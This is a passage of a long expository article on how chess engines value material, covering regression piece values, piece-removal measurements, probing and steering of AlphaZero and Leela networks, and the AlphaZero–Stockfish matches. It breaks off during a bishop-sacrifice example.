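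Kaufman's calculation also led him to reject the usual explanation, that White has traded off active pieces, since Black's exposed king roughly makes up for White's lost time. Dan Heisman, the chess teacher who republished the article, agrees with the verdict but thinks activity contributes to it. He thinks the newly opened file gives Black's rook a route towards White's king, so the position is worse for White than the material alone suggests.

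### The same regression on human games

Pav's regression fits the same kind of curve that Tomašev and colleagues used, but to games between people. He took about four million standard games from the chess site Lichess, played in 2013 and 2014 with at least five minutes per player, and sampled one position at random from each. He estimated that a knight is worth 2.9 pawns, a bishop 3.2, a rook 4.6 and a queen 9.6.

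Pav treated several things that could distort such a fit. The most obvious is skill, because a better player is more likely both to be ahead in material and to win anyway, so a plain regression credits some of the skill to the pieces. He therefore added the difference in the players' ratings to the formula. Ratings are only noisy estimates of skill, so he then added further artificial noise, watched how the fitted values shifted, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This turned out to matter little. A knight was worth 195 rating points with the correction and 197 without it. (A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, leaving draws aside.)

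Unsettled positions mattered far more. If White has just captured a knight and Black is about to recapture, White is a knight ahead in the count, but only until Black's move. When Pav dropped every position in which the next move was a capture, the knight rose from 2.4 pawns to 2.9 and the queen from 8.0 to 9.6. Tomašev and colleagues mention no such filter in describing their fit, so temporary imbalances may have distorted AlphaZero's values too.

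The values also change during a game. Between half-moves 10 and 19, an extra pawn was worth 23 rating points and an extra knight 97. Between half-moves 80 and 89, the pawn was worth 92 and the knight 264. The pawn's value grows by a larger factor, presumably because the pawn is closer to promotion. A passed pawn one step from promotion was worth as much as a knight. The exchange was much steadier, worth 1.6 to 1.8 pawns in every stretch from the 30th half-move on. That is close to Kaufman's 1¾, though the two studies used different players, methods and decades of games.

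AlphaZero's 2.58 is well above both. One possible reason is that AlphaZero is better at winning with the extra rook. Another is that its long games contain more endgame positions, where rooks are at their best. An earlier study shows how much the players matter. Medvedev (2015), in *Point Value by Regression Analysis*, fitted piece values to almost 3,000 fast games between 32 chess engines and then to the games of individual players:

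| Whose games | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 engines | 2.88 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 10.77 |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2.16 | 2.30 | 3.55 | 7.62 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2.13 | 2.43 | 3.52 | 7.86 |
| Adolf Anderssen (19th century) | 2.86 | 2.89 | 5.31 | 10.13 |

The fitted values do not show that Carlsen, a world champion, thinks a knight is worth two pawns. Medvedev suggested that people use extra material less well than engines do, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Anderssen was weaker than Carlsen and his values look like an engine's. The values that best predict results are also not necessarily the best ones to play with. When Medvedev put the fitted values into his own engine, it played no better and in some tests worse, probably because its search relied on thresholds tuned to the old values.

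### Players choose when to sacrifice

Material imbalances also don't arise at random, which is a problem for every study of ordinary games, even one that controls for ratings. A player may have blundered, or may have given up material on purpose because the position offered something in return.

Suppose one side is the exchange down in 100 games. In 60 of them it lost the exchange by accident and scores 25%. In the other 40 it sacrificed the exchange for good compensation and scores 50%. The average score is 35%. With the invented pawn weight of 0.2, a regression would value the exchange at about 1.5 pawns, although losing it by accident is equivalent to losing 2.75 pawns and sacrificing it well is equivalent to losing none. The fitted value combines both cases, so it depends on how often these players sacrifice the exchange, and it falls as they get better at judging when to do so.

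Kaufman knew about this bias. To put a rating value on a pawn, he assumed that the side behind in material has on average half the compensation it needs, an assumption he called "fair but arbitrary". This gave about 200 rating points for a pawn lost without compensation in master play. As a rough check, he took moving first as an advantage of half a move, worth about 40 rating points, which makes a whole move worth about 80. Players who sacrifice a pawn in the opening expect two or three moves in return, and 2.5 moves at 80 points each also comes to 200.

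The regression is also biased in the other direction. A player whose position is collapsing often has to give up a rook for a knight to avoid something worse. When that player loses, the regression attributes the loss to the missing rook, which inflates its estimate of what the exchange is worth. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel in AlphaZero's games, so the exchange by itself could be worth more or less than 2.58 pawns.

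An experiment can avoid the problem by removing pieces before play begins, so that the players don't choose to give them up. Pav removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish 17.1 play both sides, at several limited strengths, for 461,000 games. A missing pawn was equivalent to a deficit of 93 rating points and a missing knight to 250, compared with the 23 and 97 he had found early in human games. Early deficits in human games often come with compensation, which would produce such a gap. Pav also lists unsettled positions and Stockfish's greater skill in exploiting an advantage as possible causes, and he leaves the question open.

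### Taking one piece off the board

The removal method can also be applied to a single position, and then it measures what a particular piece is doing there. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece x in a position P as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is an engine's evaluation. They used Stockfish 17, searching 20 half-moves deep. One set of positions came from 6,925 games by Carlsen and gave 11.7 million piece values. The other came from 7,656 slow games between grandmasters in 2023 and gave 12.3 million.

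Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, trained a small network to give a value for any combination of colour, piece and square, such as a white knight on f5. They had Stockfish evaluate each position from more than 2,000 grandmaster games and gave that evaluation to every piece in the position. The network's value for a white knight on f5 is therefore roughly the average evaluation of positions that have one. White did well in such positions, and badly with a knight in a corner, as chess teachers would expect. But a strong opponent doesn't let a knight settle on f5 without a reason, so White was often better already, and an idle rook in the same position received the same credit as the knight. The values show which placements tend to go with an advantage, but not how much the knight contributes to it.

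Tang and colleagues reused that small network but trained it on the removal values. Given only a piece's colour, type and square, it missed the Stockfish figure by an average of 78 centipawns on unseen positions from the grandmaster games. Larger networks with the same inputs did no better. Adding a compressed description of the whole board reduced the average error to 65 centipawns. On Carlsen's games, the error fell from 83 to 73.

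Two black bishops on g7 illustrate the difference. Bishops are often placed there because the square is on one of the board's longest diagonals. In one position, White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block the diagonal. In the other, the diagonal is open and the bishop helps Black attack c3. Without information about the rest of the board, the predicted value was 539 centipawns for both bishops. With it, the prediction was 453 for the blocked bishop and 950 for the active one, though Stockfish's own figures might differ. The bishop's type and square are the same in both positions, so the whole difference comes from the other pieces.

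The improvement is real but modest, and it is better evidence about this network than about chess. The description of the board omits whose move it is, even though that affects every evaluation. Because many games share an opening, 6% to 8% of the test positions also appeared in training, which may make the result look better than it is. Tang and colleagues describe an error of 65 centipawns as about 0.65 pawns, but Stockfish's displayed unit no longer equals the value of a pawn. In their data, removing a typical pawn changed the evaluation by about 150 centipawns, so the error is nearer 0.4 pawns.

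### Why removal values don't add up

Averaged over all positions, the removal method gives very different values from the regressions:

| Method | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Rook minus knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Results of AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Results of Lichess games | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Pieces removed from grandmaster positions | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 | 0.5 |
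| Pieces removed from the starting position | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

Subtracting one removal figure from another seems an unreliable way to value a trade. It makes a queen worth less than two pawns more than a knight (5.14 − 3.29), yet no strong player or engine would normally give up a queen for a knight and two pawns. The same subtraction makes the exchange worth only about half a pawn, so that figure may not explain the engines' sacrifices, which AlphaZero's averages also failed to explain.

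Removing a piece from a level position usually leaves that side already losing. Tang and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's scores now follow the chances of winning, drawing and losing, so that once a side is a knight down, losing more material changes the score less and less. A change of unit alone would shrink all the values by about the same factor, so the cause is probably the network itself, which learned from evaluations that express expected results. Those evaluations hardly separate a lost position from a hopeless one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pav's starting-position experiment used game results and a curve that allows for this flattening, and found almost the same compressed values. Pav calls this surprising and has no explanation. Part of the compression might come from the rooks and queen being shut in behind their own pawns in the starting position.

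Removing a piece also changes the rest of the position. If a white rook stands behind the pawn on a2, removing the pawn opens the file for the rook, so the pawn looks nearly worthless. In one opening position, Tang and colleagues found that their network valued White's a- and h-pawns well below the others for this reason. If a removed knight was guarding a bishop, the engine captures the bishop, and the knight's measured value includes the bishop's. The researchers could not obtain a value in about 1% of cases, sometimes because removing the piece exposed a king to an illegal check.

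The values of individual pieces also don't add up to the value of the group. If two black pieces each guard the square where White threatens mate, removing either one leaves the other on guard, so neither appears to be worth much as a defender. But if both are removed, Black loses at once. Conversely, if an attack needs both a queen and a knight, removing either ends it, so each gets credit for the whole attack.

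To estimate the value of an exchange sacrifice in a particular position, one would have to remove the rook and the enemy knight together and compare the new evaluation with the original. Playing the moves out, as an engine does when it searches, would be better still, since the recapturing piece ends up on a new square and the opponent may have a useful reply.

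## How material, space and mobility appear inside the network

Fitting piece values to game results and removing pieces from the board both use only an engine's outputs. McGrath and colleagues examined the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes between the board and its output, and tested whether a simple formula could recover human concepts such as material, mobility and space from them. They also measured how well those concepts predict the network's evaluation, and tracked both results through training, starting from random weights. Kramnik was again a co-author, and the journal version appeared in 2022.

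### Reading a concept from the activations

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers. Each layer represents the position as 16,384 numbers called activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. Nobody decided what any of these numbers should stand for. The network computes the policy and the value from the last layer's activations.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another, Stockfish 8's mobility term, gives a score on a continuous scale. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation as concepts and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and many features of pawn structure. They chose Stockfish 8 over stronger versions because chess writers had already compared AlphaZero's games with that version.

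For each concept they trained a probe, which multiplies every activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the products:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Each z is an activation, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The researchers fitted the weights to 100,000 positions from human games in the ChessBase database and left the network unchanged. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each probe relied on a small part of the layer. The researchers restricted the probes in this way because a large, flexible probe could learn to calculate mobility from the piece locations, and its success would then not be evidence that AlphaZero represents mobility.

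They scored the probes on 30,000 other positions, using

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

with both sets of errors added up over all the positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. Guessing the average, which is 0, gives a total of 10, so r² is 0.6. For yes-or-no concepts they used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that coin-flipping scores 0.

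The board already contains the information that determines every concept, and the network's layers only rearrange that information so that a simple formula can extract it. For example, a bishop's mobility depends on whether other pieces block its diagonals, so a weighted sum of piece locations can't give it accurately. If a weighted sum of a later layer's activations can, the earlier layers have computed something close to mobility.

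To check that the probes measured what the network had learned, McGrath and colleagues also ran them on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights, and had them predict random numbers in place of a concept. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, probes on the raw input and the untrained network also scored low, so the trained network's high scores for those concepts come from what it learned.

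### When and where the concepts appear

The team calls its main charts what-when-where plots. Each shows the probe's score for a single concept at every layer and at successive stages of training. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 positions each.

For many concepts the scores stay low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then rise quickly. In the trained network they climb over roughly the first ten layers and then level off. The later layers probably choose between moves, or compute things that aren't on the team's list. A second training run from different random weights gave much the same plots.

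After 64,000 training steps, a probe of the network's tenth layer or any later one predicts even Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all its terms, with an r² above 0.75. The probe's typical error is at most half the spread of the scores. That is a close fit for a network that never saw a human game or a Stockfish evaluation, but the probe's prediction can still differ widely from Stockfish's score in single positions.

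McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, usually halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish 8's search plays out such captures before evaluating a position, but AlphaZero's may evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. The disagreement therefore comes from how the two engines search and shouldn't be read as a difference in how they value the queen.

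The network also looks ahead a little without any search. One concept is whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if allowed to move. Its score keeps rising through the layers, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's replies.

Some parts of mobility can be found in the network without a probe. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, to break each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without reference to human concepts. One pattern in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. The network combines information only from neighbouring squares at each step, so it needs several layers to work out a bishop's full range. A pattern in the third layer appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. The team identified these patterns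 by looking at sample positions and could not explain most of those in the later layers.

Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to read at any stage. For example, a probe did badly at counting the pawns on squares of the same colour as their own bishop. The method may be at fault, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a formula that can use only a few activations may miss some of them.

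### Why material becomes harder to read

The plots for material depend on how one defines it. A count of one side's pieces on the 1-3-3-5-9 scale is easy to read at every layer and every stage of training, even from the raw input, which lists where the pieces stand. The difference between the two sides' counts is harder to read with a probe limited to a few activations. It becomes readable only as the network trains, and the scores rise with depth. So the network develops a compact signal for who is ahead in material, and the signal lasts into its late layers.

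After about 100,000 training steps, the scores for Stockfish 8's own material and imbalance terms, which adjust the plain count, instead peak in an early layer and then drop sharply in the later ones. The score for the threats term does the same.

McGrath and colleagues connect the drop to a claim in *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's 2019 book on AlphaZero's games, that the program judged unequal material differently from Stockfish 8. The drop fits that claim, but it could also occur if the network uses Stockfish-like quantities as an intermediate step and then discards them, or keeps them in a form that a weighted sum can't read. The plain difference in material stays readable, so the drop reflects a weaker match with Stockfish's scoring, not a loss of information about who has more pieces.

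### Predicting the value from six concepts

A concept that a probe can read may still have no effect on the evaluation. The team therefore ran a second test in the opposite direction, and tried to predict the network's value output v from human concepts:

predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is now a concept score for the position. The formula has the same form as the one Tomašev and colleagues fitted to game results, but this one is fitted to the network's own output, before any search. The team refitted the weights at successive stages of training.

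The team began with the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions where at least one number differed. The piece weights settled near the textbook values after about 128,000 training steps. The team minimised the average size of the errors, because minimising squared errors made the piece weights systematically too low. Tomašev and colleagues had minimised squared errors in their earlier estimates, and their ratios between pieces would be unaffected only if every weight shrank by the same proportion.

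Next they used six Stockfish 8 terms together: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from position to position. A typical difference in a term with a weight of 0.4 therefore moves the prediction twice as far as a typical difference in a term with a weight of 0.2.

Material was the first term to gain weight, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, around when probes could first detect many concepts. Space gained weight late, and its weight stayed comparatively low. Imbalance received a small negative weight and made almost no difference.

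In his report *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Peter Doggers points out that the weight of material later falls from its plateau while the weights of mobility and king safety rise. This doesn't establish that AlphaZero came to value material less, because material and mobility overlap. A side that is a rook ahead also has all the rook's moves, and the formula divides the rook's value between the two terms. If the network's evaluation starts to follow mobility more closely, some of that value can shift to the mobility term even though the rook is worth as much as before. The piece weights, which settled near the textbook values, are a better guide to a rook's average value.

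Positions from outside AlphaZero show roughly how well material alone indicates who is better. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, collected 200,000 positions from Lichess games. The engine's score favoured the player to move by 125 to 250 centipawns in half of them, and favoured the opponent by the same range in the other half. The player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the favourable positions and 5.5% of the unfavourable ones. Material is therefore a very strong clue, but in nearly two out of five favourable positions the player to move had no extra material, so the advantage came from something else.

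### What the low weight for space can mean

The low weight for space looks surprising, because chess players talk about space a lot and admirers of the engines often praise how the engines use it. There are at least three explanations.

The network might really give little importance to space. In that case, it would evaluate a cramped position as no worse than a free one with the same material, king safety, threats and mobility.

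Stockfish 8's space term might be a poor measure of what players mean by space. It covers only twelve central squares, and its weight falls as pieces leave the board. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study of Leela, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the endgame version of the term is zero in every position. Many positions in a database of complete games are endgames, where the term is close to zero regardless of the position. A network could represent space much better than this term does and still show a low weight for it.

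The remaining possibility is that mobility already accounts for most of the benefit of space. Players want space largely because it gives their pieces room to move. Suppose that one unit of extra space usually brings 0.6 units of extra mobility, and that the network's value depends on mobility with a weight of 0.3 and on space not at all. A fit with both terms gives space a weight of zero, but a player who gains a unit of space still gains 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 on the scale inside the formula through the added mobility. Each weight in such a fit measures what a term adds when the others stay the same, which they rarely do when space changes.

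These explanations make different predictions. If the mobility term already captures the benefit of space, the weight of space should rise when mobility is left out of the fit. If the space term is a poor measure, a better count of space should get a higher weight, and the existing term should do better in positions with most of the pieces still on the board. If the network ignores space, none of these changes should help. Overlap with mobility seems the most likely explanation, with the crude measure adding to it, because it would be odd for a network to learn that mobility matters but miss one of its main causes. But the published fit can't separate the three because it includes all six terms together.

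The fit also has the same weakness as Stockfish's own sum. If the network gives space the most weight when the enemy king is exposed, the fitted formula would spread that effect over several terms or miss it.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

The team also asked whether a strong player would notice the same development in AlphaZero's games. They took versions from four stages of training, played neighbouring versions against each other, and gave Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote down his impressions before he saw the numerical results. The table compares his remarks with the measurements from about the same point in training.

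| Training steps | Measurements | Kramnik on the games |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to affect the predicted value | Crude judgement of material, which it loses in complicated exchanges |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count | Solid on material, but overrates its own attacks and underrates the opponent's |
| 64,000 | A probe can read Stockfish 8's total score well | Better at king safety and at long-term sacrifices, and somewhat stronger everywhere |
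| 128,000 | Piece weights settle near the textbook values | Much better at telling which attacks will work, so it sometimes accepts a sacrifice, defends and wins with the extra material |

The two accounts agree well on material and king safety. Kramnik's has no separate stage for mobility or space, although mobility gained weight together with king safety. The last row is also a reason not to treat sacrifices as a sign of strength, since between 64,000 and 128,000 steps the network improved partly by learning to take the material and survive.

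Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten quiet openings and ten sharp ones, all considered equal, and each pair of versions played 1,000 games from each set. The version at 64,000 training steps was 365 rating points stronger than the one at 32,000 from the sharp openings and 343 points stronger from the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 points from the sharp openings and 123 from the quiet ones. The gains were larger from the sharp openings, as Kramnik expected, but the quiet openings also produced many more draws (58% against 34% in the later pairing), and draws reduce the rating difference whatever their cause. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial.

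Familiar openings appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, after the network had learned the basic value of the pieces. Networks trained from different random weights came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's main third moves are a pawn move, 3...a6, and a knight move, 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin Defence. Of four networks, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90% and two gave 3...a6 between 85% and 90%. The two moves are about equally good, so self-play can reinforce either preference. The order in which concepts appeared varied less between networks than the choice of moves.

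Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 began with 1.e4, and human players widened their choice of first move over the next two centuries. AlphaZero instead started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

### Why a readable concept may not be in use

A high r² shows that a concept correlates with some combination of activations. The network may be representing something else that usually accompanies the concept, and its evaluation may not depend on the concept.

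Press and Golubev ran into the same problem when they asked language models to explain engine moves. They gave each model some positions that followed a good move and some that followed a weaker one, and asked for a feature that separated the two groups. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" fit every example. But the pawn also stood on d6 in similar positions where a later mistake had lost the advantage, so it wasn't the reason Black was better. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on new positions, which guards against coincidences in the sample but not against a feature that accompanies the probed concept in nearly all human games.

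The most direct way to test whether a concept affects the evaluation is to change only that concept, but in chess this is often impossible. Suppose an enemy rook attacks a queen that stands in front of its own king. Moving the queen off the line would remove the threat but expose the king to check, so two concepts would change at once. Adding space without adding mobility is nearly as hard. One can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may produce a combination that no real position would cause, and the later layers may then produce meaningless output.

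A probe can also miss a concept that the network does use. If the network marked a capturable queen at the square it stood on, a probe with few weights would learn the most common squares and miss the others. So a low score is only weak evidence that the network lacks a concept, and no r² threshold shows that it has one.

### Centre control in a transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, extended the probing to a transformer, the newer kind of network behind today's language models. It has 270 million parameters and plays at about grandmaster level without search. Its makers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations, so it isn't self-taught.

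Researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network for six concepts that human experts had attached to positions, including control of the centre, knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and open lines. They also assembled 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Players rated above 2200 labelled these positions, 40 for each concept. If the network has a general notion of centre control, a probe trained on ordinary chess should also work on Chess960.

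| Probe for centre control | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weighted sum | 77.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression | 70.6% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 65.9% |
| Small neural network | 57.2% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 56.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that concept recognition falls by 10% to 20% in Chess960 and that the network relies on memorised patterns. Guessing would score about 50%. With all three probes, recognition of centre control falls the least of the six concepts, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points, while knight outposts lose 9 to 12 points. With only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, a few points could be chance. The neural probe, which can use the most information, does worst throughout, probably because there were too few labelled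 positions to train it.

The change with depth is larger. Logistic probes for the six concepts score 70% to 85% in layers 2 and 5 but only 50% to 65% in layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien". A plainer explanation is that they took the activations that go with the network's chosen move, which by the last layers need to encode little more than how good the move is. The network may already have used concepts such as "centre control" by then. In AlphaZero most concepts stayed readable to the end, although material and threats, as Stockfish 8 scores them, faded in a similar way.

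### Leela's last layers and the fear of sacrifices

Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's activations as well as reading concepts from them. They took a 15-layer transformer from the Leela project, used it mostly without search, and sent each layer's activations straight to the network's policy output. This gives the move probabilities the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. In their tournament, the full network played at a rating of about 2270, and the version that stopped one layer earlier played at about 1670.

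Sandmann and colleagues tested these partial networks on chess puzzles with one clearly winning move. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In 87.3% of them the solution gave up material, and in 68.3% the network's final choice was a quiet move. In one puzzle, a rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 10 but 12% in the final output, behind two rook moves that kept the material. Stockfish gave the sacrifice a winning score of +6.1 and the other two moves roughly 0.

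An earlier group had shown that this network represents moves further along the winning line, and Sandmann and colleagues found that it still did so in the forgotten puzzles. They could read the player's next move in that line from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. When they cut the connection that carries this information, the network often gave the winning move a lower probability.

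To find out what had changed between the middle and final layers, researchers measured which Stockfish 8 evaluation terms each layer's moves tend to improve. They calculated how much every legal move changed a term, then averaged the changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises the player's threats by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that lowers them by 10, its average for threats is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 centipawns. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers gave high probabilities to moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

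The researchers then found the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way in the next-to-last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network's success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Random shifts of the same kind had much less effect. This is stronger evidence than any probe gives, because changing the activations changed the moves.

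Steering some other concepts also helped, though less, and concepts associated with captures and checks tended to help more, so part of the effect may be a general push towards forcing moves. The causal tests cover only one network. Puzzles are also an unrepresentative sample, because composers and collectors look for positions where a surprising move wins. In ordinary games, the final layer's preference for cautious moves helps, as the jump from 1670 to 2270 shows.

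Human players are reluctant to give up material, and although Leela is self-taught, its last layers add some bias against it in these positions. Searching mostly overcomes this bias. Leela found 53.7% of the forgotten solutions with a search limit of 8 positions and 97.8% with a limit of 800. The search succeeds because the value output rises once the sacrifice is on the board, from an average 21.6% chance of winning to 75.6%. These sacrifices all lead to a forced win. A long-term sacrifice with no such ending may depend much more on the evaluation.

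### Chessformer and the geometry of the pieces

The design of Leela's latest networks reflects some of the geometry behind mobility. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. In every layer, each square gathers information from the others, and the network calculates how much weight to give each one. Language models base this weight partly on the distance between words, but distance is a poor guide on a chessboard, because a bishop can go from a1 to h8 in a single move even though no two squares are farther apart. Chessformer therefore calculates an extra attention score for each pair of squares from the whole position.

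In one example, the network gathers information for a white rook on c1. The ordinary part of its attention picks out important pieces, the extra part picks out squares a rook's move away, and their sum points to a pinned black knight on c5. The extra part differs from square to square but changes fairly little between positions, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary part. The extra part still adapts to the stage of the game. In one part of the Leela version, the pattern covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves in the endgame, when kings become active.

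The design made the network much stronger. The Leela version, with 191 million parameters, reaches a rating of about 2374 when it plays its policy's first choice without search. An older Leela network of similar size, without the transformer design, reaches 2096. The 270-million-parameter transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed reaches 2299 and needs about 56 times as much computing per move. With search, the new network added more than 100 rating points to Leela. Leela then won a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final, and two more events there in which Stockfish also played.

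Monroe and colleagues also looked for readable features, using a method that breaks a network's calculations into thousands of simpler parts. Many of these parts respond to familiar patterns such as forks and pins, and because the network treats each square as a separate unit, one can see where on the board a feature is active. They call these findings preliminary. They analyzed Maia-3 rather than the self-taught Leela version. They had trained Maia-3 on Lichess games to predict human moves, so it is unsurprising that it contains features for forks and pins. Finding out whether Leela contains the same features, or a readable one for space, would require a separate analysis.

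## When engines give up material for activity

AlphaZero's reputation for sacrificing material comes from two matches DeepMind arranged against Stockfish. Chess enthusiasts raised serious objections to the first match, and DeepMind resolved most of them in the second.

### The two matches against Stockfish

In the 100-game match against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White and only 3 with Black. It also beat Stockfish in 100-game matches from each of the 12 openings most popular with human players.

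McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, lists the main complaints about the match conditions. Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined, and it ran on an unusual number of processor cores. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for critical ones. According to ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018), others complained that AlphaZero used a supercomputer.

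A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a new match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), it also had tables of solved endgames and 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, for a score of 574.5 to 425.5.

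A score of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 rating points, roughly half the lead of about 100 points that the 64% score gave in 2017. ChessBase, however, called this roughly the same result as in 2017, worth 104 rating points. Fairer conditions may be one reason the margin fell, and another is that slower games between engines end in more draws.

The team also varied the conditions:

| Change | Result |
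|---|---|
| Newer Stockfish, from January 2018 | AlphaZero won by a similar margin |
| Strong opening book for Stockfish | Stockfish won many more games with White but lost the match |
| Opening positions from the 2016 engine championship | AlphaZero won |
| AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's time | AlphaZero won |
| AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's time | Stockfish won |

The results at reduced time largely resolve the complaint about hardware. Giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time is much like running it on a machine ten times slower, so its chips would have to give it an unfair advantage of more than tenfold to explain the result. But the matches can't show how AlphaZero would do against a Stockfish with a learned evaluation, since every version it played had a hand-written one.

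### How players described the style

DeepMind gave Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and twice British champion, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, access to unpublished games and evaluations. They arranged their findings by theme in *Game Changer* (2019).

One theme is the outpost, a secure square for a piece. AlphaZero was good at finding outposts, sometimes even for its king. Another theme is the rook's pawn, on the edge of the board, which AlphaZero often pushed up to the enemy king and left there. A white pawn on h6, for example, takes the g7 square away from a castled king and is close to promotion if the game reaches an endgame. The book also has a chapter on sacrifices for time, space and damage. A player may give up a pawn to gain moves while the opponent captures it, to open lines and gain room for the other pieces, or to break up the pawns that shelter the enemy king.

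Sadler and Regan also stress how AlphaZero restricted the opponent's pieces. In the game they call "Endgame class", AlphaZero, playing Black against Stockfish, had a pawn on a3 that Sadler considered one of its best assets. On move 31 it played a different pawn to c5, which let White's knight take the a3-pawn. While the knight was away, Black pushed its g-pawn to g3 and shut White's king in the corner. Black didn't regain the pawn for good until move 50, and Stockfish resigned on move 57 with its king still shut in.

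Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in a *Science* editorial quoted by ChessBase that AlphaZero "prioritizes piece activity over material". He was pleased that it had a dynamic style like his own. He argued that programs usually reflect their programmers' prejudices, but that a self-taught program's style "reflects the truth".

In DeepMind's blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that the program seems to place "less value on 'material'". In the *Science* paper, they wrote only that its sacrifices suggest a "more fluid, context-dependent positional evaluation" than earlier programs had. The first claim is that AlphaZero values material less in general, while the second is that the value it gives material varies more from position to position, which could be true even if the average value were the same.

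### A bishop for a pawn

The ninth of the ten games DeepMind published in 2017 contains a typical long-term sacrifice. Mackenzie (2017) goes through the game move by move in *How AlphaZero Wins*. AlphaZero had White, and Stockfish chose a poor line of the French Defence that left it with a passive position. After 29 moves each side had a queen, a rook, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) and six pawns. Black's bishop on b7 was nearly useless. Black's own pawns on d5 and e6 blocked it in one direction, and White's pawn on b5 guarded a6 and c6, so the bishop could safely move only to a8 or c8.

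On move 30, AlphaZero's bishop took a pawn on g6 that another pawn defended. If Black had recaptured at once, White's queen and knight would have broken through. Stockfish first took White's knight, White's queen recaptured, and then Black's pawn took the bishop. White had given up a bishop for a pawn, a loss of two points on the textbook scale.

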